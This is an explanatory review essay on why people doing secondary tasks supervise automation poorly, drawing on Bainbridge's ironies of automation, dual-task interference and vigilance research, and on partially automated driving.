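# Divided attention and the monitoring of automation: why people doing other tasks supervise automated systems poorly

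## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

People supervise an automated system when they watch a machine do the work and stand ready to step in if it fails. Airline pilots do this with autopilots, control-room operators with power stations and chemical plants, and now drivers with cars that steer and hold their own speed. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a driver heading home to Houston one night in February 2024. His Ford was steering itself while he followed directions on the centre screen to a charging station. He was still responsible for watching the road, but he did not react to a car stopped in his lane.

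The supervisor is the person monitoring the automated system (much of the literature says "operator"). An automation failure is any event that the automation should have handled but did not, whether because it broke down or because it met a situation beyond its design. A secondary task is anything the supervisor does besides supervising. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how badly secondary tasks impair supervision, and why.

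### From doing to watching

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what changes when a person stops doing a task and starts watching a machine do it. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, gloss this as a solution that increases the problem. Her first example is a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Those tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them.

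Automation usually leaves a person with the jobs of monitoring it and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge worried that an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over, usually when something is already wrong. At that point, she argued, the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, but a secondary task adds to the load.

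Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Someone running a plant by hand has this picture in mind, and it consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions that will be useful later. Building it takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once has very little information to go on.

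Citing wartime and post-war research on long watches, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. She concluded that alarms would have to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The supervisor also can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, not check them as they are made, because the computer has the job precisely because it does it better.

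Bainbridge remarks in brackets that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at to control the plant, but may be just as poor as any supervisor at noticing changes in the others. This remark probably matters most for divided attention, because it suggests that manual control makes people look at what they need for the work without making them more observant in general. Once they no longer control the plant, nothing forces them to look. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, draw the same contrast between direct control, which involves planning, deciding, and choosing and carrying out responses, and passive monitoring, which only requires a person to scan sources of information and compare them with what they should show. They cite laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed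 from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately.

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and "impossible" is a strong claim to base on research about watching for rare signals. She also did not think that automation always makes things worse. She reports work by Ephrath and Young in which people performed better with manual control when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator.

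### Selective, sustained and divided attention

Supervising an automated system takes more than one kind of attention. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) describes selective attention as focusing on a particular stimulus or goal, sustained attention as the ability to stay engaged in a relevant activity, and divided attention as managing mental resources across several stimuli or goals. A driver uses selective attention to pick out the brake lights ahead from the billboards and the dashboard, sustained attention to keep doing so forty minutes into the drive, and divided attention to follow both the road and a map.

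These three kinds of attention overlap (Rann and Almor treat selective and divided attention as part of what supports sustained attention), but each can fail separately. A driver with no phone or map can lose concentration after an hour on an empty motorway. An alert driver can miss a stopped car in the first minute because of a glance at the screen. A third can watch the road throughout and miss the small icon showing that the driver's hands must now be on the wheel. "Vigilance" usually refers to sustained attention, where the events to detect are rare and unpredictable.

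People divide their attention when they share it between tasks over the same period, even if they never do both at the same instant. A driver who reads a map on a screen has to alternate, because the eyes cannot look at the screen and the road together. A driver on a hands-free call is also dividing attention but can keep looking ahead, so any interference from the call has a cause other than looking away.

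### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers measure supervision by sorting what the supervisor does into four outcomes. Reacting to a failure is a hit, and not reacting to one is a miss. Reacting when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and leaving a working system alone is a correct rejection.

Counting misses alone can mislead, because people miss things for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which grew out of early radar research, separates how well someone can tell a failure from normal running (sensitivity) from how much evidence that person wants before reacting (the criterion). Let $H$ be the hit rate, meaning hits as a share of all failures, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, meaning false alarms as a share of all the occasions when nothing was wrong. Let $z$ convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In the simplest version of the theory,

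$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity and a higher $c$ means a more reluctant supervisor. Suppose one supervisor has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. That gives a $d'$ of about 2 and a $c$ of 0. Another has a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.023, which gives the same $d'$ and a $c$ of about 1. The reluctant supervisor misses about three times as many failures while being no worse at telling failures from normal running.

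A secondary task could increase misses by leaving the supervisor with poorer information or by making them want more evidence before breaking off from the other task. The supervisor must also notice a problem, such as a stopped car ahead, in time to respond, so studies of supervision usually need to measure reaction times as well as hits. When an experimenter stages only one failure per participant, they cannot calculate $d'$ for each person and can only compare how many people in each group missed the failure and how late the others responded.

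Designers of automation face the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms. The adaptive cruise control in the Houston driver's Ford keeps a set speed and a set distance from the car in front. Above 65 mph, by design, it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle and brake suddenly in traffic. That worry is reasonable, but Ford's design reduces false alarms by allowing more misses, and the driver has to catch each one. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention this limit.

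### Tasks that come with the job and tasks people choose

Some secondary tasks are part of the operator's job. Pilots have to talk to air traffic control and manage fuel while the autopilot flies, and Rann and Almor point out that many operators' jobs require them to handle several tasks at once. Automation is often installed in large part to give operators time for these other tasks. Bainbridge cites a study of pilots who planned more during aircraft emergencies when they had an autopilot, apparently because it freed them to think about other things.

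A person's other duties can take up the attention that supervision needs. Gouraud and colleagues recall the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a cockpit indicator light, which was part of their job, and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude and that the aircraft was slowly descending.

Other secondary tasks are the supervisor's own choice, such as reading a message on a phone while driving. Navigation falls in between, since the driver needs it for the trip but decides when to look and for how long.

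In most laboratory studies, the experimenter assigns participants a task, such as keeping a cursor on target or balancing fuel tanks, while an automated system handles something else. Most drivers choose their other tasks, so laboratory results are hard to apply directly to driving and could overstate or understate the harm of divided attention. They may overstate it because a driver can save the phone for an empty stretch of road and put it down when traffic thickens, while a participant has to keep tracking the cursor. They may understate it because participants know they are being scored and can guess that the automation will fail at some point. A driver on a familiar commute has neither reminder, and a message from a friend is probably harder to drop than a tracking task.

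### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of a driver's eyes

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) defines the scale the car industry uses to describe automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Level 2 (partial automation) and Level 3 (conditional automation) matter most for divided attention.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. SAE's chart, in a copy from PAVE (2026), a public-education group for automated vehicles, includes the instruction "You must constantly supervise these support features". Drivers must watch the road at all times, even when the car allows them to take their hands off the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, has a hands-free mode on certain mapped highways, but the car's manual states that drivers are responsible for watching the road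 throughout. A driver could easily mistake permission to let go of the wheel for permission to stop paying attention.

At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. In its guide *levels of automation*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade group, gives the example of a feature that drives at low speed in dense traffic on a divided highway. When the traffic clears, the conditions no longer hold and the driver has to resume driving. A Level 3 driver therefore has to remain able to notice a takeover request, whereas a Level 2 driver has to notice the problem without being prompted.

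The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns in *Level 3 Automated Driving* that in rare cases, such as a mechanical failure in the vehicle, the driver may have to take over without any request from the car. This raises a smaller version of Bainbridge's question about who watches the alarm system, since a driver who is allowed to look elsewhere would have trouble noticing that the car had failed to make a request it should have made.

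SAE's levels divide responsibility between car and driver, but they are not evidence that a driver can do what a level requires. Whether drivers can do what Level 2 requires is disputed.

### Why a secondary task should make supervision worse

The argument has four premises:

1. A supervisor catches a failure only by attending to the right information while there is still time to act.
2. A secondary task takes attention away.
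3. When automation is reliable, people take that attention from the automation rather than from the other task.
4. Many failures come without an alarm and leave little time.

If all four hold, a supervisor with a secondary task will miss more failures, or react to them later, than one who only supervises.

The argument depends on all of these premises. If people could do both tasks without doing either one worse, the secondary task would be harmless. If they protected their supervision and let the other task suffer, a driver who was texting would write worse messages but catch just as many failures. And if a loud alarm sounded half a minute before every failure, a supervisor who had looked away could look back in time.

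A person supervising an automated system clearly has to attend to the right information in time, but attending means more than looking (Bainbridge's log-keepers looked at every number they wrote down). A second task takes some of that attention away. John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that attention "is weakened by being divided", and *Mill and Mental Phenomena* connects his observation to modern laboratory work. How much it weakens seems to depend heavily on which two tasks a person combines.

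The claim that people take attention from the automation in particular is less obvious and more open to challenge. One reason to believe it is that neglecting most other tasks has quick, visible effects. An untended cursor drifts off target and an unanswered message stays on the screen, but a person who stops watching reliable automation usually sees no consequence, perhaps for months. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which people looked at the raw information less often when automation was handling a task than when they did it by hand. They also describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people monitoring automation missed many of its failures when they had other tasks to perform, but not when monitoring was their only task. Looking less often might still be sensible if the automation hardly ever fails and the time can be spent elsewhere.

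Whether failures come silently and leave little time depends on the system. The Ford's cruise control gives no sign that it will not brake for a stationary car. Bainbridge described a subtler case, in which an automatic controller keeps compensating for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. A driver may also have little time to react, since a car at 70 mph covers about 100 feet every second. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, rather than relying on a person. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

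The conclusion is that supervisors with a secondary task do worse than supervisors without one, which could be true even if both do badly. If undistracted supervisors caught 60 failures in 100 and distracted ones caught 40, the conclusion would be right, but both groups would miss too many. Taking away a driver's phone does not make the driver a good supervisor, and Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring apply even to people with nothing else to do.

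The comparison also assumes that a supervisor without a secondary task uses the spare attention to supervise, which is not among the four premises and may not be true. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots who had more automation and did not interact with it tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. If an idle supervisor's mind wanders anyway, a secondary task takes less attention from supervising than it appears to, and a light one might even help by keeping the person alert.

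## Why two tasks interfere with each other

A secondary task can take attention away from supervising in several ways. Some delay a response by only a tenth of a second, while others leave the supervisor unaware that anything has happened.

### What the eyes can cover

Drivers have to alternate between a map and the road because people see fine detail only in a small area around the point where they are looking. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, distinguishes focal vision, which people use to recognise objects and read text, from ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and gives a sense of orientation and movement. Ambient vision remains effective away from the centre of gaze, so a driver can glance at the dashboard and keep the car in its lane.

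This helps a supervisor less than it helps someone driving by hand. A partially automated car already keeps itself in the lane, so the driver's remaining job is mostly to recognise things, such as a stationary car ahead, and that takes focal vision. A supervising driver who looks at a screen is therefore probably doing very little of the job, whereas someone driving by hand would still be doing part of it.

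Tasks also interfere when they do not compete for the eyes at all, so there must be other limits too.

### One decision at a time

Experimenters study this interference by giving people two very simple tasks almost at once. Someone might press a key to show whether a tone was high or low, and also name a letter that appears a fraction of a second after the tone. People usually respond to the tone at about their normal speed, but they respond late to the letter, and the delay is longer when the gap between tone and letter is shorter. Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period, by loose analogy with the moment after a neuron fires when it does not normally fire again.

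*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed several decades of these experiments. The slowing appears even when one signal is a sound and the other a picture, and when people answer one with a hand and the other with the voice, a foot or the eyes. Competition for the same sense or limb therefore cannot be the main cause. Pashler defended Welford's 1952 explanation, the central bottleneck, which holds that people can choose only one response at a time. They can perceive a signal or carry out a movement while doing other work, but they must finish choosing a response to one signal before they can start choosing a response to another.

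Suppose that a person needs 100 milliseconds (ms) to perceive a signal, 150 ms to decide on a response and 100 ms to make it, so that either task alone takes 350 ms. A tone sounds, and a light comes on 50 ms later. Measured from the start of the tone, the two tasks run as follows:

| | Tone | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Signal starts | 0 ms | 50 ms |
| Perception ends | 100 ms | 150 ms |
| Decision starts | 100 ms | 250 ms |
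| Decision ends | 250 ms | 400 ms |
| Response ends | 350 ms | 500 ms |

The person has perceived the light by 150 ms but is busy deciding about the tone until 250 ms. The decision about the light starts 100 ms late, so the response to the light takes 450 ms instead of 350 ms. More generally, if $P$ is the time a person needs to perceive a signal, $D$ the time to decide about it and $s$ the gap between the signals, the delay is

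$$W = \max(0,\; P_{\text{tone}} + D_{\text{tone}} - s - P_{\text{light}})$$

which here is 100 + 150 − 50 − 100 = 100 ms. With no gap the delay would be 150 ms, and with a gap of 150 ms or more it would disappear.

The theory makes some counterintuitive predictions. If the decision about the tone took 80 ms longer, both responses would come 80 ms later. But if the light were so dim that the person needed an extra 60 ms to perceive it, the response to it would come no later, because the person would have spent those 60 ms waiting anyway. Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller. A slow customer at the window holds up the person behind, but that person loses no time by filling in a deposit slip slowly while waiting.

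The experiments he reviews mostly bear this out. Several found that dimming the later signal mattered less when the two signals came close together. McCann and Johnston made the later decision harder by shuffling which key went with which shape, which added about 60 ms to the response regardless of the gap between signals. Pashler and Christian had people answer the earlier signal with three key presses instead of one, which took 489 ms longer in one experiment but delayed the other response by only 64 ms. On the simplest version of the theory, the other response should not have been delayed at all by the extra key presses. And people searching a briefly shown display for a green T did almost as well while choosing a response to a tone as they did when the tone came well before the display.

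That last result matters for supervision because it suggests that people can look for something while deciding about something else. Pashler concluded that the bottleneck covers choosing responses, retrieving memories and some of the more demanding operations on images, such as mental rotation, but does not cover recognising familiar things. A driver trying to remember an exit number would occupy the bottleneck even though nothing around them required a response.

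Driving practice does not seem to remove the interference between tasks. In *Central interference in driving*, Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006) had people in a simulator brake when the car ahead showed its brake lights, and also report by hand or voice how many times a sound or a visual signal had occurred. Participants braked more slowly when the two tasks came closer together in time.

The delays are short, however. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, even a simple button press can delay another response by half a second or more, which adds about 7 metres to the braking distance at 30 mph. A delay of that length could decide whether a car stops in time, but it cannot explain drivers who react several seconds late, or the Houston driver, who did not react at all.

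Pashler's own account makes these long lapses harder to explain. He suggests that people can drive while thinking about something else because they keep monitoring the road in parallel and can quickly drop the thought when they detect a pedestrian or a looming car. If so, a driver deep in thought should brake a fraction of a second late at worst. A driver who kept returning to a message before dealing with the road could brake much later, but the delay would come from the order in which the driver did the two tasks, which the bottleneck does not determine.

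### How much a task demands, and of what kind

In 1973 Kahneman proposed a different kind of limit, a general pool of mental effort. Under this capacity theory, performance suffers when two tasks together demand more effort than the pool holds. People can split the effort in any proportion, so both tasks may continue at once, but less well. The theory explains why a driver can chat on an empty road but falls silent at a difficult junction. It has trouble explaining why two equally difficult tasks can interfere with a third to very different degrees, and Kahneman acknowledged that some interference came from other sources.

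Wickens's answer was that there are several pools. He compared more than fifty studies of people doing two tasks together and found that they managed better when the tasks used different mental structures. Sometimes experimenters could make one task harder without any loss on the other, which should not happen if both draw on a single pool that is already fully in use. His multiple-resource theory now has four dimensions:

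- The stage of processing: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out actions.
- The code: spatial material uses different resources from words.
- The sense: hearing uses different resources from sight.
- The visual channel: focal vision uses different resources from ambient vision.

Using different resources reduces interference without abolishing it. Someone who listens while watching still draws on a shared capacity for perception.

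Wickens and his colleagues turned this into a simple score. Each task counts 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and the pair gets another point for each dimension on which the two tasks overlap. The total runs from 0 to 8. If watching the road from a self-steering car is an easy task that is visual, focal, spatial and mostly perceptual, some common secondary tasks would score roughly as follows (the scores are illustrative, and a different judge might move some of them by a point):

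| Secondary task | Demand of both tasks | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying an unfamiliar map on the centre screen | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Reading a short message | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hands-free call about something difficult | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Familiar music | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The map has the highest interference score because it uses all the same mental resources as watching the road. The call scores much higher than the music, although neither needs the eyes, because a difficult conversation is more demanding.

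Wickens reports that Horrey and Wickens tested a slightly modified version of the model in a driving simulator. They combined three levels of road difficulty with three ways of presenting an extra task: by sound, on a display near the driver's line of sight, and on a display lower down. The model's scores accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the combinations harmed drivers' responses to unexpected hazards, and 92% of the variation in how much they harmed the extra task. The fit is impressive, but it covers nine conditions, and the researchers were testing their own model. The model predicted lane keeping poorly. Wickens attributes this partly to the model leaving out ambient vision and partly to drivers protecting their lane position at the expense of other things.

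The score also omits several things that matter to a supervisor. It ranks combinations of tasks but doesn't show whether any of them is safe, or which of the two tasks will suffer. It doesn't account for time either, so a driver who reads a map in four half-second glances would get the same 7 as one who stares at it for six seconds.

Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured such delays in simplified cockpit tasks. Eight students kept a cursor on target with a joystick, kept fuel tanks at the right level and watched for engine malfunctions, first separately and then in combination, or in the reverse order. No task was automated. When the students only had to watch for malfunctions, they identified nearly all of them. Adding the cursor task slowed their responses to malfunctions by an average of 1.47 seconds, and adding the fuel task instead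 slowed them by an average of 1.75 seconds. They still identified more than 93% of malfunctions with either task added, so counting only misses would have shown little of the interference.

These delays are more than ten times as long as the one in the tone-and-light example. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought that scarce mental resources were the main cause, but the tasks occupied separate windows on one screen, so some of the delay probably came from looking at the wrong window. They also noticed that students doing all three tasks seemed to put the cursor task ahead of monitoring, despite instructions to treat the tasks equally. The bottleneck alone would not produce that preference, and Wickens treats how people prioritize tasks as a separate part of his model that researchers still understand poorly.

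### Where the two theories disagree

When two tasks need the same thing at the same moment, a person can work on both at once but more slowly on each, according to a capacity theory, but according to the bottleneck theory, one decision stops until the other has finished.

It is hard to test whether people share capacity between two tasks or switch between them. When experimenters tell people to give more weight to one of two continuous tasks, performance on that task rises smoothly as performance on the other falls, and researchers have often taken this as proof that people divide their capacity by degrees. Pashler objects that switching back and forth would produce the same smooth curve, because each score is an average over many responses. He compares this to two households that use the same plumber for a day, where it would be misleading to say that they shared him if he spent the morning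 at one house and the afternoon at the other.

Pashler looked for a case where capacity sharing and a bottleneck would predict different results. He gave people two choice tasks, sometimes with both signals arriving together, and told them to treat the tasks as equally important. If they could share capacity, some of them should have worked on both decisions at once and finished both somewhat late. Instead, most people's responses fell into two separate clusters, as expected if they had to complete one decision before starting the other. The rest gave both answers together in a fixed pattern, which also fits a bottleneck because a person can make two decisions in turn and then give both responses at once. Pashler accepted that one experiment could not rule out sharing.

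The evidence for multiple resources comes from longer and more realistic tasks, and shows that how much two tasks interfere depends heavily on the senses and codes they use. This is compatible with a bottleneck in choosing responses, which Wickens treats as a special case of his own theory, in which the resource for choosing responses is very scarce. The debate has since shifted to whether the bottleneck is built into the mind. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts the view that people cannot choose two responses at once with the view that they work on one at a time as a strategy.

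The two theories differ on how much a car designer can expect to gain by replacing a screen with a voice. Both imply that the change helps, because the driver can keep looking at the road. Multiple-resource theory suggests that it removes most of the conflict when the spoken task is easy, but bottleneck theory implies that a driver who is deciding what to say would still be slow to decide to brake.

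### The cost of switching

When people alternate between tasks, the switch itself may take time, as Jersild showed in 1927. In the kind of task pair he studied, a person might read one number aloud, add six to the next, read the one after that, and so on. People took hundreds of milliseconds longer per item when they alternated like this than when they did the same task every time.

Jersild's effect is an extreme case, because either response could be correct for the same number and the person had to keep track of which one was due. Pashler thinks people can usually keep two tasks ready if each has its own signals, as a phone and a road do. They still prepare each task less well than they would prepare one alone, and they take time to adjust. In one experiment he describes, people needed 400 to 600 ms to benefit fully from a cue about how best to approach the next task. A driver may therefore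 be slow for a moment after looking back at the road from a phone.

That is still well under a second. Switching could delay a supervising driver more if the situation had changed in the meantime, because the driver would have to rebuild the up-to-date picture that Bainbridge described. The laboratory tasks don't require people to maintain such a picture.

### Looking without noticing

People can completely miss a large object while looking toward it because their attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and none of the limits above explains it. In an early demonstration by Neisser, people watched a film of two teams passing a ball and counted the passes. They counted accurately, but most did not notice a woman walk through the game with an umbrella.

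*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports the best-known version of this experiment. Viewers counted the passes made by three players in white shirts. After about half a minute, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, faced the camera, thumped her chest and walked off. Half the viewers missed her. Simons recalls in *But did you see the gorilla* that some of them had looked straight at her.

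eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Failures of Awareness* reports that people counting the passes of a team in black noticed the gorilla more often, because its colour was closer to what they were following. The difficulty of the counting task also affected how often people noticed it. But *Gorillas in our midst* found no sign that people noticed an unexpected object more often when it appeared near the place they were attending to. Moving a driver's messages up to the windscreen would shorten the eye movement, then, but might not make the driver notice what is behind the messages.

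A gorilla is a poor comparison for a stopped car, though, because it had nothing to do with the viewers' task and nobody had asked them to watch for intruders, whereas a driver knows that obstacles matter. In 2010 Simons made a sequel for viewers who were expecting a gorilla. They saw it but missed other unexpected events. So knowing what to look for helps, but probably only with that thing. Supervisors seem to fall between the viewers who expected nothing unusual and those who expected a gorilla, since they know that the automation may fail but often don't know what the failure will look like.

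*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a 2003 experiment by Strayer, Drews and Johnston. People drove a simulator by hand past a series of billboards, with and without a phone conversation, and then took a surprise test of which billboards they had seen. Drivers on the phone were just as likely to have looked at a billboard, but they recognised fewer of them. White and O'Hare later found a similar loss among pilots who held a phone conversation during a simulated flight.

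The drivers looked at the billboards equally often, so something other than where they looked must have caused the difference. Strayer and his colleagues concluded that the conversation impaired how well drivers processed what they were looking at. The experiment does not quite prove this, because a driver could have seen a billboard clearly and then failed to store it in memory. A sensible driver might also choose to neglect billboards when busy. The result casts the most doubt on measures of attention that rely on eye direction alone, because it suggests that a driver can look at the right place but take in less while talking.

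### Hands-free calls

The best everyday challenge to the claim that a secondary task takes attention from supervising is a hands-free call. Under multiple-resource theory, a call uses few of the mental resources needed to watch traffic. Drivers can also stop talking when the road gets difficult.

The billboard experiment suggests that a conversation still impairs drivers somewhat. The braking experiment by Levy, Pashler and Boer suggests one reason, which is that choosing what to say would compete with choosing to brake. Pashler also reports informal work with Whipple in which silently subtracting sevens from a number interfered drastically with tasks that required choosing a response, but less with watching for a signal. On that evidence, a call should mainly delay drivers' reactions and leave their ability to notice things fairly intact.

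That seems to conflict with the billboard findings. One possible explanation is that people in the laboratory monitoring tasks knew exactly what signal to watch for, while nobody had told the drivers to look for billboards. If so, a call would interfere little with a supervisor's ability to notice a specific warning light, but more with the ability to spot whatever might go wrong. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

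Drivers might not pause even when they can. Wickens lists several ways people divide attention badly outside the laboratory, including letting interruptions draw them away and giving sounds priority over what they are looking at. He cites phone use while driving as an example of the harm.

### Highly practised pairs

With practice, some people can learn to do two simple tasks together with almost no slowing. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, trained eight students to say "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and to press one of three keys according to where a circle appeared on a screen. They told the students to treat both tasks as equally important and paid them for fast, correct answers. In the first session that combined the tasks, the spoken response was 121 ms slower, and the key press 46 ms slower,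 than when the students did one task repeatedly. By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials of each task, these delays had shrunk to 11 ms and 4 ms, too small to distinguish from zero.

These results could still fit a bottleneck if the two decisions no longer overlapped in time. The students pressed the key after about 280 ms but took over 450 ms to speak, so they may have finished deciding about the circle before they were ready to decide about the tone. To address this possibility, Schumacher and colleagues trained eleven other people with a harder arrangement of keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. Five of the eleven still became almost as fast when doing both tasks together as when doing each alone, while four remained much slower when doing both.

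The researchers concluded that there is no permanent bottleneck and that people differ in how boldly they schedule overlapping tasks. Timing data may not fully support that conclusion, because Byrne and Anderson (2001) built a computer model of the mind that makes central decisions strictly one at a time, and it reproduced refractory-period results that other theorists had explained with parallel decisions. Still, the claim that making two choices at once always noticeably impairs performance looks wrong.

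This result offers little reassurance about supervising automation, because the students practised the same few signals thousands of times, with a warning half a second before each trial. Automation failures are rare, vary in form and often come without warning, so almost nobody gets that much practice at catching them while reading messages. The skill was also fragile. When Schumacher and colleagues brought back the original students and told them always to answer the tone first, the key presses slowed markedly whenever the circle closely followed the tone, and key-press errors rose from 2.6% to 12%.

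### People who seem to show no cost

Watson and Strayer reported in 2010 that a few people seem to show no dual-task cost. The five people with almost no cost in the experiment by Schumacher and colleagues had trained for several sessions on a single pair of tasks, so their results do not show that they could combine any two tasks that well. The people with the largest costs tended to be the slowest when they did one task alone, which suggests that some of the difference came from general speed or caution.

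If some people can do a second task without supervising any worse, the claim that a secondary task takes attention away holds for most people rather than for everyone. However, Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite work by Sanbonmatsu and others in which talking on a phone reduced drivers' self-awareness, so feeling unaffected by a call is poor evidence of being one of the exceptions.

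## Watching for rare events, and whether a second task helps or harms

A supervisor with no secondary task can still miss an automation failure, especially after a long period without one. If watching is dull enough to put people to sleep, a conversation or a game might help more than it harms. This is probably the best reason to doubt that secondary tasks make supervision worse, but its strength depends on why people get worse at watching over time.

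### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory version of the job that the psychologist Norman Mackworth built. For two hours, observers watched a pointer move around a plain white dial in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report its rare double jumps. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, detections fell by about 10% to 15% over the first half hour and then more gradually over the remaining hour and a half.

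Researchers usually measure the vigilance decrement by this fall in detections, but they also count a rise in response times over a watch. The term refers to change over time, not overall performance. An observer who detects only 60% of signals throughout a watch performs poorly but shows no decrement.

According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth also found that telling observers how well they were doing, giving them a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that observers could still see the double jumps late in a watch, but could not keep themselves ready for them just by trying.

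Later experiments mostly found the same steep early fall followed by a flatter stretch. Hemmerich and colleagues caution that this pattern is a group average, which individuals rarely follow closely. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour is therefore a rough guide, and some people's attention will fail well before that.

### Missing more or reporting less

Detections can fall during a watch because sensitivity ($d'$) falls or because reluctance ($c$) grows. Suppose a supervisor's hit rate is 0.84 at the start of a watch and later falls to 0.69. The table shows three ways this could happen.

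| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.84 | 0.023 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if more reluctant | 0.69 | 0.006 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Later, if less sensitive | 0.69 | 0.067 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if not attending 18% of the time | 0.69 | 0.019 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

A more reluctant supervisor raises about a quarter as many false alarms as before, while a less sensitive one raises about three times as many. The last row describes a supervisor who performs as well as before while attending, but attends only 82% of the time. This supervisor has 18% fewer hits and 18% fewer false alarms, so the formulas give a lower $d'$ and a higher $c$, even though neither changes while the person is watching.

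Psychologists have disagreed since the early 1960s about whether people watching for rare events become less sensitive to them over time or only more reluctant to report them. Klein and Feltmate recount that Broadbent and Gregory found only more reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. In the 1970s Parasuraman argued that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. See and colleagues later combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule did not predict it.

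Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these declines could be artefacts. If observers rarely raise false alarms to begin with, then as they become more reluctant to report a target, their hits fall but their false alarms stay near zero, which lowers their calculated sensitivity. To test this idea, the researchers had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. Some participants also saw lures, the names of animals without four legs, which were added to produce enough false alarms to count. When the analysis compared only targets with lures, participants became more reluctant over time but no less sensitive.

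Klein and Feltmate think this argument ignores much of the earlier research, and that rejecting every loss of sensitivity would go too far. They describe newer analyses that estimate lapses separately by checking how often people miss even strong signals. One analysis found lower sensitivity, greater reluctance to report signals, and more lapses. When other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

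Lapses are probably the most dangerous of the three for a supervising driver. A driver who is reluctant to respond would still brake for an obvious obstacle such as a stationary lorry, and a less sensitive one should still see it, but a driver whose attention has lapsed could miss it.

Observers may also grow more reluctant to report signals simply because they begin by expecting too many and then learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. It would apply especially to reliable automation, since a driver who has gone months without seeing a failure has learned to expect almost none.

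### Boredom, exhaustion and other thoughts

One group of theories attributes poor monitoring to too little stimulation. On this view, the job is so monotonous that people stop engaging with it and carry on mindlessly. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse with one undemanding task than with two tasks, and others in which people did better when the task was more varied or engaging.

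The opposing theory is that watching is exhausting. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance is hard mental work and stressful. An observer has to make the same fine judgement repeatedly without rest, and uses up limited mental resources faster than they can recover. In support of this, people usually rate vigilance tasks as demanding and report more distress afterwards. They also tend to do worse when events come faster or signals are harder to see, and lack of sleep makes the decline steeper. A weakness of the theory is that its supporters seldom say what these resources are. Some researchers have proposed the brain's supply of glucose, but Hemmerich and colleagues think the evidence is too limited to tell.

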